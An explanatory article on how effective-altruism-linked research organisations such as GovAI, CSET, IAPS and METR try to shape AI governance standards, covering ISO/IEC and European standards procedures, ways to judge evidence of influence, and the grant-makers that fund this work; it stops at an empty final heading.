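# How effective-altruism-linked research organisations shape AI governance standards

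## Effective altruism, AI governance standards and what counts as influence

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It took off in the 2010s in universities, philanthropy and online communities, with a focus on causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Some of its donors also fund research on how governments and companies should govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These research organisations try to get their ideas into technical standards, voluntary codes, company policies and laws. People disagree about how far they succeed, partly because they use the words "standard" and "influence" loosely.

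### Why some effective altruists work on AI

*Effective altruism*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes a project of finding out how to do the most good and acting on the findings. The description does not specify how much to give away or which cause to support, so a person could accept all of it and spend a lifetime working on malaria nets. Nor is it a theory of right and wrong, as utilitarianism is, although adherents commonly assume that doing good means improving wellbeing and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

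Longtermism, which many effective altruists reject, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that people who will live in the far future matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some things we do today could make their lives better or worse, or decide whether they live at all. The last claim is the hardest to support, since the effects of most actions fade within decades. Longtermists see reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, as the best candidate for a lasting effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic illustration in 1984, comparing peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference in badness between the two wars is much greater than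 that between peace and the lesser war, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents later generations from existing.

To choose between causes, adherents usually look at scale, tractability and neglect. Scale is the good that comes from solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglect is the percentage increase that one extra dollar buys. Multiply them, and the intermediate terms cancel to leave the good done per extra dollar. (A dollar goes ten times as far on the neglect factor in a field that spends $10 million a year as in one that spends $100 million.)

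Effective altruists who ranked AI among their top priorities argued that a system more capable than people, with goals its developers did not intend, might kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. They also argued that very few people were working to prevent this, and that early technical research and early rules could lower the risk. The argument does not require longtermism, because if the danger is real and only decades away, protecting people alive today is reason enough to act. The claim that the problem is neglected depends on when it is made, and it weakens as funding grows. Tractability was always the hardest part to show. Work on governance standards is one answer, since a few pages of text can change what every developer in a market does once a regulator adopts them.

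### Five kinds of AI governance standard

In the broad sense, an AI governance standard is any written norm that governments, standards bodies or the industry expect AI developers to meet. These norms vary widely in how binding they are.

| Kind | Who writes it | Example | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | Committees of a recognised standards body, with national votes | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it |
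| Government framework | A public agency | The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Voluntary, though a public buyer or a legislature can demand it |
| Code of practice | Experts whom a public authority convenes | The EU's code for general-purpose AI models, of July 2025 | Voluntary to sign; the legal duties behind it are not |
| Company framework | The developer itself | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company can rewrite it, unless a statute holds the company to it |
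| Legal rule that incorporates any of these | A legislature or regulator | The EU's AI Act, where it relies on harmonised standards | Binding |

Only legal rules bind developers that have not agreed to them. Voluntary standards matter because they can be reused in other documents, including binding ones. In a 2019 essay for United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* series, Peter Cihon acknowledged that companies mostly adopt standards by choice and that a malicious actor could disregard them. But he noted that governments have written standards into treaties, policies and procurement contracts, and that the United Nations has used ISO standards to develop arms control guidelines. Once a buyer puts a voluntary standard into a contract, the seller has to meet it. Cihon was then a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which has itself received EA funding,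 so his advocacy is also an example of EA-linked work on standards.

### How a formal standard comes about

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, called SC 42. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, and these bodies cast the votes. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure. The new edition took effect on 5 October 2026, according to the timetable ISO (2026) sent its committees in May.

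A standard starts as a proposal from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee or the management of ISO or IEC. An outside organisation can also make a proposal if it holds "category A liaison", a status for non-profit bodies with an international membership. The committee's participating countries, called P-members, then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least five of the approving countries (four in a committee of 16 P-members or fewer) also nominate experts to do the work.

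Those experts form a working group and write the text. National bodies appoint them, but they sit "in a personal capacity" and do not represent those bodies. The group takes no formal national votes at this stage and redrafts until it reaches consensus. Outside organisations in liaison can also contribute, but they cannot vote at any stage.

Next, the draft goes to the national committees. In each participating country, a "mirror committee" of companies, officials, academics and other interested parties has at least eight weeks to work out a national position and send comments. The international committee must respond to every comment but does not have to accept it. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This does not require unanimity,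 so objectors have a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft. If the experts already agree, the chair can skip this stage.

At the enquiry stage, every national body has 12 weeks to vote, including those that did not help write the draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 20 for and 10 against, and 10 other countries also vote. The P-members' votes just meet the two-thirds threshold, but if even one of the other 10 countries votes no, 11 of the 40 votes are negative and the draft fails. Each national body consults stakeholders in its own country, and ISO says their comments form the basis of the country's vote.

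If the draft passes without technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If the working group makes technical changes, a final draft goes to another vote, which lasts six weeks and has the same two thresholds. Nobody can change the technical content after that, and the standard is published within six weeks of approval. A project lapses if it has not reached the final vote after 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to a year. Someone who wants to change a standard therefore has the most opportunity to do so in the working group, a fair amount during national comments, and almost none by the end.

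### The European route and the presumption of conformity

In the European Union, the same sort of committee work can have legal effect. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, EU legislation of this type has stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. For the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, the Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is behind schedule. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not draft the standards.

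The drafting, enquiry and formal vote resemble those at ISO, but the counting differs. Under its *Voting policy*, CEN counts the votes on requested standards twice, once for all its members and once for a smaller group labelled "Blue-type" members. If the two results differ and further discussion does not settle the matter, the smaller group decides. National bodies must then adopt the European standard as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standard, as CEN-CENELEC require for all full European Standards.

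Publication alone does not give the standard legal force. The Commission first checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The standard is still voluntary, and a company may instead argue from the text of the law, as Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2025) point out in a guide on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns on AI policy. But a company that departs from the standard gives up the presumption. If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission may adopt "common specifications" of its own, according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page.

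*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot earn the presumption of conformity, so a working group's choice between "shall" and "should" has legal consequences. International standards do not automatically qualify either. The Commission found that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and it asked for a new standard.

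There is also a gap for the most capable models. Article 40 of the AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, allows the presumption of conformity for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many products. But the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems and leaves out the duties of general-purpose models. The code of practice covers those models, which are the ones that worry researchers of existential risk, but it does not carry the presumption.

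### What "EA-linked" means

An organisation is EA-linked if it has a documented tie to the movement through its founders, main funders, staff or stated aims. An institute is strongly linked if its founders met through EA, it depends on one EA donor for funding and it states longtermist aims. A university centre that took one grant from the same donor is only weakly linked, so calling both "EA organisations" hides an important difference.

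An AI company can have one kind of tie to effective altruism without having others. Open Philanthropy, the EA-linked grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. This financial tie is weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed then or what the company wants now. At Anthropic, Scribner reports, *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among the early staff and funders, though neither the chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor the president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

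Many organisations that journalists or opponents describe as EA reject the label. Some do so because it is inaccurate. Most of their staff may have had nothing to do with the movement, for example, or their money may come from many places. Organisations also have reason to avoid the association. The fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange and once a leading figure in EA, damaged the movement's reputation, and in September 2026 the US Defense Department attacked it by name. Grant records, founders' careers and mission statements are therefore better evidence of an organisation's ties to EA than its own denials or other people's accusations.

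### Four grades of evidence of influence

In a hypothetical case, the Harrow Institute, a small research organisation, receives $2 million from an EA donor to study the testing of AI models. One of its researchers, Dr Lind, joins an ISO/IEC working group through her national standards body. Three years later, the finished standard requires developers to repeat their safety tests after any major change to a model, as the institute had recommended. Did the donor's money change the standard?

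The grant and the seat establish only proximity. Dr Lind was one of perhaps thirty experts in a group that works by consensus, and the national bodies commented and voted after the group had finished. She may have missed the meeting where the group settled the clause, or argued for the clause and lost before another country brought it back at enquiry. The grant is even weaker evidence, because donors choose people who already agree with them, and the institute might have recommended the same thing with someone else's money.

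Matching text is better evidence, provided the wording is unusual enough. If the standard repeats a phrase such as "material capability change" from a Harrow report, and no earlier document contains it, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Similar content is weaker evidence, because engineers in aviation and medicine were retesting modified products long before the Harrow Institute existed, and both the institute and the working group could have borrowed the idea from them.

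Minutes, a log of comments or an acknowledgement showing that Dr Lind proposed the clause and that the group accepted it would be better evidence still. Such records are hard to obtain for formal standards. Pouget and colleagues note that confidentiality rules forbid the European experts to reveal the contents of working drafts or details of discussions in progress. Outsiders often have to rely on what participants say about themselves, and participants who must report to a donor have a reason to claim credit.

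Even a signed draft in Dr Lind's handwriting would not show whether her presence changed the outcome. If four national bodies had already submitted comments asking for repeated tests, someone else would have written the clause. Evidence that the result would have differed without her might consist of an earlier draft that lacked the clause, no requests for it from other parties, and opponents who withdrew their objections only when Dr Lind offered a narrower wording. Nobody can rerun the committee without her, so any judgement about her influence is probabilistic, and it will usually be firmer about a single clause than about a whole standard.

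The same test can also miss real influence. Pouget and colleagues describe how working groups sometimes drop divisive material to get a draft through. If the Harrow Institute had helped to keep a clause out, there would be no text to match. Influence on the agenda is even harder to trace, because an expert who persuades a national body to propose a standard on model testing may write none of the document that the committee publishes years later.

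## The organisations, their origins and what they produce

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, some years before effective altruism had a name. The institute first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Research on AI governance came later, and most of the organisations that now specialise in it are younger still. Their purposes and their ties to the movement differ a good deal, though outsiders often treat them as one bloc because several share founders, staff or board members.

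| Organisation | Began | Purpose | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Study big-picture questions about humanity's future | Closed in April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Study threats to the survival of the human species | Active |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm | Active |
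| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018, with forerunners from 2016 | Research AI governance and train people to work on it | Active; independent of Oxford since 2021 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | Analyse the security implications of new technologies | Active |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | By 2021 | Help the UK government prepare for extreme risks | Active; formerly Alpenglow |
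| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | 2022 | Reduce large-scale risks from AI by research and advocacy | Active |
| METR | 2022 | Test AI models for dangerous abilities | Active; called ARC Evals until December 2023 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | 2023 | Research policies to reduce risks from the most capable AI | Active |
| SaferAI | 2023 | Improve how AI developers manage risk | Active |
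| AI Standards Lab | 2023 | Draft text that standards committees can use | Active |

### The university centres

FHI's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small part of the gift was enough to employ a few people for three years. AI became the institute's main focus almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller about machines far more capable than people.

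The institute's tie to EA grew with the movement. Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, was a key figure in founding EA. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, effective altruists took up FHI's ideas about existential risk, and FHI in turn began to choose its topics by asking where its own work would make the most difference. FHI was strongly linked to EA by the time Open Philanthropy became its most important funder, but until 2016 the Oxford Martin School supplied about 60 per cent of its funding.

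Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who joined in 2006, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and recalls that one small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Ough also found fault with FHI. Staff had irritated the university by, for example, travelling without risk assessments, and a former colleague thought that FHI suffered badly for being uncooperative. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but the request was poorly received. The faculty's account is largely missing, since the university has offered only a vague statement. Sandberg concedes that his history is not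 unbiased, and the magazine that published Ough's article takes money from Open Philanthropy.

The philosopher Huw Price, the scientist Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER at Cambridge, according to the university's page *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. They announced it in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became CSER's first executive director. Tallinn has since become a major donor to work on AI risk. CSER has a real but looser tie to EA through him and through staff who moved between the two universities. Price and Rees were senior Cambridge academics whose reputations did not depend on EA.

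Tallinn also co-founded FLI in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. FLI campaigns and funds research, and it has worked on nuclear and biological risks as well as AI. Some of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy.

### GovAI's separation from Oxford

GovAI's origin can be dated to either 2016 or 2018. Its founder, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, ran a research group at Yale from 2016 and a programme within FHI from 2017. GovAI says he founded the centre itself in 2018, but its director, Ben Garfinkel, counts from the Yale group when he marks its tenth anniversary in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

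GovAI had become FHI's largest team by the time it left the university in 2021, to escape the faculty's restrictions, according to Sandberg. The immediate trigger was a senior post that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe. Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his Oxford post. The staff chose to set up an independent non-profit. But an employee of a leading AI developer would now help to lead an organisation that studied how to regulate AI developers. GovAI responded with rules on conflicts of interest and at that time took no money from private companies.

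GovAI has strong ties to EA. At the end of that first year, Garfinkel reported that its new advisory board consisted of Dafoe, Ord, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of CSET. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Its page *Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists GovAI as a programme it supports for working on a high-impact problem, but not as a recommended charity, and has no further information on GovAI's cost-effectiveness. In 2021 GovAI's leaders still spoke of supporting longtermist work on AI governance. By its 2025 report, the mission was to help decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI", which does not require a longtermist view.

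### The policy organisations

CSET, at Georgetown University in Washington, has ties to EA through its founders and main funder, but its stated purpose is national security. Open Philanthropy provided most of its starting money. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had argued in print in 2007 for giving priority to the risk of human extinction. Toner, who helped found CSET and became its interim executive director in September 2025, once worked for Open Philanthropy. Yet CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) is mostly about China's armed forces, semiconductors, biotechnology and the American workforce.

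CLTR focuses on the British government. In 2021 it published *Future Proof*, a report on the country's resilience to extreme risks, with Ord as first author and contributors from FHI, CSER and GovAI. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech.

A larger group of organisations appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, identified several well-funded groups that had emerged in Washington within months, most of them linked to EA. Rethink Priorities, an EA-linked think tank with an Open Philanthropy grant for AI governance, funded IAPS. CAIS, co-founded in San Francisco by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, also had Open Philanthropy funding and had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

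METR began as a team under Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had received money from Open Philanthropy. It tests models, and its staff have helped shape AI companies' own safety policies. SaferAI, which Siméon Campos founded in France, rates those policies and takes part in European standards work. The AI Standards Lab grew out of AI Safety Camp, a research programme for volunteers. One of its members, Koen Holtman, co-wrote the guide to European standards with Pouget and Emborg. SaferAI and the Lab have only a weak tie to effective altruism, in that they belong to a research community in which many effective altruists work.

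Some leaders keep their distance from the movement. Hendrycks credits 80,000 Hours, an EA careers service, with steering him towards AI safety, but denies being an advocate of EA. Daniel Colson, who once co-directed a project to start EA student groups at every college, runs the AI Policy Institute, another of the new Washington groups. Matsakis reports that Colson tried to separate himself from the movement after Bankman-Fried's arrest, and that he said anonymous donors from technology and finance had funded the institute's launch. Both men's positions are consistent with their past ties to EA, since people can enter a field through a movement without adopting its philosophy, or leave the movement later.

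### Research papers and draft rules

FHI's successors still produce mostly academic work, and much of it could have come from any policy institute. In 2025 GovAI published research on the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and on whether AI makes lawyers more productive. CSET reviewed nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards to identify which companies sell AI to the army.

Other papers address questions that rule-writers have to settle. In December 2025 Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated how much harm could follow if an AI model passed a test of dangerous biological knowledge. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. On his model, which combines past cases with expert estimates, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1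 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends as much on the assumed severity as on what the AI can do. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reached similar medians, though all of them were very uncertain. Companies and regulators need estimates like this, even rough ones, to decide which test results should trigger which safeguards.

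Some of the organisations also write text that others can adopt. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes work on how specific a rule should be. A legislator can require that AI systems be "safe and secure", or can name the protocol by which a developer must test them, and GovAI's researchers advised on when to move from general wording to specific wording. They also wrote a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and later proposed STREAM, a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A 2019 report urged AI researchers to take part in standards work because, as the Future of Humanity Institute noted, leading developers were absent from it.

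According to IAPS's *2025 Year in Review*, the Chip Security Act, a US bill, incorporated IAPS's work on verifying where advanced chips are. A second US bill, Stop Stealing Our Chips, reportedly incorporated IAPS's proposal for a whistleblower programme at the agency that enforces export controls. These claims are specific enough to check, but they are IAPS's own.

### Tests, consultations, guides and training

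An evaluator such as METR gives a model a set of tasks, such as long programming jobs, and records how often it succeeds without help. Developers and governments can then write rules that refer to the result. CAIS also builds tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions it produced with the company Scale AI in 2025. Owain Evans and two junior scholars at FHI had earlier helped create a test of whether models answer truthfully, and Ough reports that major developers still use it.

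Much of these organisations' routine work is answering governments' questions. In 2025 CSET's staff testified to committees of both houses of Congress and responded formally to the Trump administration's request for information on skilled immigration. GovAI says that the EU's code of practice drew on its expertise in 2024. GovAI also reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Carnegie Endowment, which do not share its origins. Influence is easier to trace through consultation responses, which are dated and usually published, than through briefings in ministers' offices, which leave no such record.

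FLI's website on the EU AI Act has a different audience. Companies and lawyers with no interest in existential risk use it because it is convenient. It presents the Act article by article, with summaries, guides such as the one by Pouget and colleagues, and a tool that companies can use to check which duties apply to them. The site can affect which provisions readers notice and how they first understand them.

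GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship. It hosted 36 fellows in 2024 and a record 74 in 2025, and former fellows have gone to the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and Google DeepMind. In a survey, the average respondent guessed that the programme had brought their career forward by a year and raised their future impact by half. But applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, so GovAI could pick people who were likely to do well in the field anyway.

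### Conferences and open letters

FLI organised the two conferences that did most to bring AI researchers and existential-risk researchers together. At the first, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, academics and people from industry met privately to discuss the long-term future of AI. The conference produced an open letter calling for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial as well as more capable. The letter came with a list of research problems and did not ask anyone to slow down. Elon Musk then funded an FLI programme of research grants, and FHI's researchers were among the recipients.

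The second conference took place at Asilomar, in California, in January 2017 and ended with 23 principles. The organisers kept only those that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, which favoured general wording. One principle is that developers should not cut corners on safety to win a race. Another is that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Signing was voluntary and there was no means of enforcing the principles, although California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution.

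FLI asked for much more on 22 March 2023, when it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators and for the tracking of large concentrations of computing power. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

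In May, CAIS took the opposite approach with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular rule, so people who disagreed about practical questions could still sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all did, though none had signed the call for a pause. The statement was therefore good evidence that concern about extinction extended well beyond EA, but it gave no indication that the signatories would accept a binding standard.

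### The size of the research field

Papers are easier to count than briefings, and a count gives a sense of the size of the wider field in which these organisations work. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, which found 3,437 documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". The latter term usually means a risk that a large share of humanity will die or suffer a severe loss of wellbeing.

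They sorted the results by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less the more documents cite it. If 200 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, any two of them gain only a two-hundredth of a point of similarity from it, whereas a report that only those two cite gives them half a point. Software then grouped the documents into clusters. The team dropped documents with few or no links to the rest and read titles and abstracts to remove clusters on other subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Four concern sources of danger: AI, climate change, pandemics and new biotechnologies. Five cover the field's founding concepts, the governance of catastrophic risks, ways to manage them, ways to reason about them, and how to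 feed people after a disaster. The last is on transhumanism, the idea of using technology to overcome human biological limits.

Output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the most common topic, followed closely by climate change. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60 per cent of the publications. Roughly three-quarters of all authors were men, as were all of the ten most prolific, many of whom worked at four specialist institutes, including FHI and CSER. Jehn and colleagues inferred authors' gender from first names, a method that is crude for individuals but adequate for showing a gap of that size.

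However, the map is a poor guide to AI governance. The largest theme in the "governance" cluster is solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), and the cluster's share of the literature has shrunk over time. The count leaves out comments sent to standards committees, and it includes a GovAI paper on compute thresholds only if OpenAlex lists the paper and the paper uses one of the two search phrases.

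## Who pays for the research

Most of these organisations have little to sell and depend on grants. The money usually comes from shares in a technology company or cryptocurrency, then passes through one grant-maker, sometimes two, before it pays a researcher's salary.

### From donor to grantee

The largest source of funding is the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that they decided not to hire staff for it. Instead they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a separate organisation that could also advise other donors. That organisation became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff research causes and recommend grants, which the donors fund.

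Funders first choose a cause, and the choice of AI rested more on judgement than on measurement. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) traced it through documents and interviews in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early organisation working on extinction risk from AI. He agreed with many of its views, but few people who seemed qualified to judge them had endorsed it. Open Philanthropy changed its mind in 2015 after a "shallow investigation" of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. An open letter from FLI and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had persuaded Karnofsky that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about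 the problem than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. The funder therefore took much of its evidence from people whose organisations it later supported, and by Karnofsky's account no outside profession could check it. He called the approach "hits-based", meaning that a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

Once a funder has set a budget for a cause, its staff look for people to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, for example, invited individuals and organisations to submit expressions of interest by 25 January 2026 for research, training or general running costs. Public grant records can be very brief. One entry states that Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 over two years to the Effective Institutions Project for fundraising, advice to philanthropists, and research and outreach on AI governance. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding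 Situation*, compiled from grant databases, puts Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at $257,000 and its average at $1.67 million, so a few very large grants evidently account for much of the money.

When a grant runs out, the organisation has to convince the funder again, and neither side has much to go on. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter, point out that nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented. Environmental donors can measure water quality or carbon emissions. Donors concerned with AI must use indirect signs of success, and which signs they pick depends on their theory of what lowers the risk. If a grantee wins the trust of an AI company, one funder will see progress and another will see capture. Funders also ask what would have happened without the grant, which adds another layer of guesswork. (Campos founded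 SaferAI, so he writes as a participant in the field as well as an observer of it.)

### Programme staff and recommenders

Coefficient relies on specialists who study an area for years. They can compare an applicant with others they have funded and follow its work between grants. But Campos and Schiff note that people with the right technical skills are hard to hire and keep, which limits how many proposals a funder can assess well. If the relevant specialist finds an applicant's work unpromising, the applicant has few other ways to get funding.

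The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the main channel for Jaan Tallinn's giving, relies on several recommenders to allocate its grants. Each estimates how much good successive sums would do at a given applicant. Software then divides the money according to those estimates and the weight the donor gives each recommender.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $100,000 to allocate. Ana scores a $100,000 grant at 10 for a testing laboratory, 6 for a training course and 0 for a legal clinic. Ben scores it at 10 for the clinic, 6 for the course and 0 for the laboratory. If each share goes where its recommender thinks it will do most good, the laboratory and the clinic get the money. A committee that averaged the scores would have put the course first, with 6 against 5 for each of the others. In practice, recommenders also lower their estimates as the sum grows, because a second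 $100,000 usually achieves less than the first. This stops an enthusiast from putting everything into one favourite.

SFF's method therefore suits an unusual project with one strong supporter, and it produces many smaller grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding in 2025. AI received $34 million, or 86 per cent of the money, and the average across all causes was around $440,000 per organisation. The donor still has a part in the decision, since somebody has to choose the recommenders and decide how far to trust each one.

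### The sums, and the largest funder's share

In the table below, the figures for the years up to 2023 come from the *Overview*. The figure for Longview Philanthropy, which directs money on behalf of wealthy donors, comes from *AI safety funder bulletin*. Coefficient's total comes from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

| Source | Whose money | Period | Sum | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
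| Open Philanthropy | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | To about 2023 | About $336m | AI safety, including $46m in 2023 |
| Coefficient Giving (the same body) | About four-fifths from Good Ventures | 2025 | Over $1bn | All causes |
| SFF | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | 2019 to about 2023 | About $53m | AI safety, including $30m in 2023 |
| SFF | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $34m | AI |
| Gift to FLI | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | 2021 | $665m in cryptocurrency | One organisation |
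| FTX Future Fund | Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues | February to August 2022 | About $32m | AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 2025 | Over $60m | Grants it directed |

Open Philanthropy provided between about a third and three-fifths of AI safety funding in 2023, depending on what is counted. It spent about $46 million that year, while SFF spent about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and projects, spent $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share of this $80 million is 57 per cent. The share falls to 41 per cent if we add about $33 million for academic funding, individual donors and two grant programmes that AI companies announced that year. It falls to 32 per cent if we also add $32 million for safety teams inside four AI companies, a sum that the *Overview* estimates from team sizes and typical salaries.

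Of the three figures, 57 per cent is probably the most realistic for an organisation like GovAI, which cannot draw on the payroll of a company's safety team. The companies' grant programmes were also for technical work. But the figure is rough, because the sums combine technical research with governance and count some money twice under different names, such as the $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023.

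Counting Buterin's $665 million gift to FLI changes Open Philanthropy's share of the funding more than any of these adjustments. Up to about 2023, Open Philanthropy had supplied 78 per cent of the AI safety money from the four funds (its own, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund). Including the gift lowers that share to 31 per cent. The *Overview* leaves the gift out of its annual totals, which is sensible for most purposes because FLI could spend the money on its own campaigns while everyone else went on applying to Open Philanthropy. But FLI had less reason than almost any other organisation in the field to worry about Open Philanthropy's opinion.

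### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety, a faster rate than Open Philanthropy's in the following year. It promised $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for work on alignment theory at Cornell. It also promised AI Impacts $250,000 for a survey on when AI would exceed human performance.

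FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Grantees who had been promised money but not paid had to look elsewhere. Others had to return many of the grants made after 11 August as part of the bankruptcy process. An organisation that hired researchers in September with a new grant could owe money it had already spent on their salaries. The *Overview* warns that even its $32 million figure may be too high, since FTX may never have paid some of the listed grants.

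Other donors tried to fill the gap. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five new grant-making bodies from the start of 2023, but new bodies do not always bring in new donors. Lightspeed Grants, which began in 2022 with plans to distribute $5 million, got most of its first round from Tallinn, who was already funding SFF. Campos and Schiff take the collapse as evidence that relying on a few rich donors leaves a movement vulnerable to those donors' actions, and they argue that a broader base of supporters would make it more resilient. The risk in this case was unrelated to the quality of the grantees' work.

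### Redwood Research and the Anthropic listing

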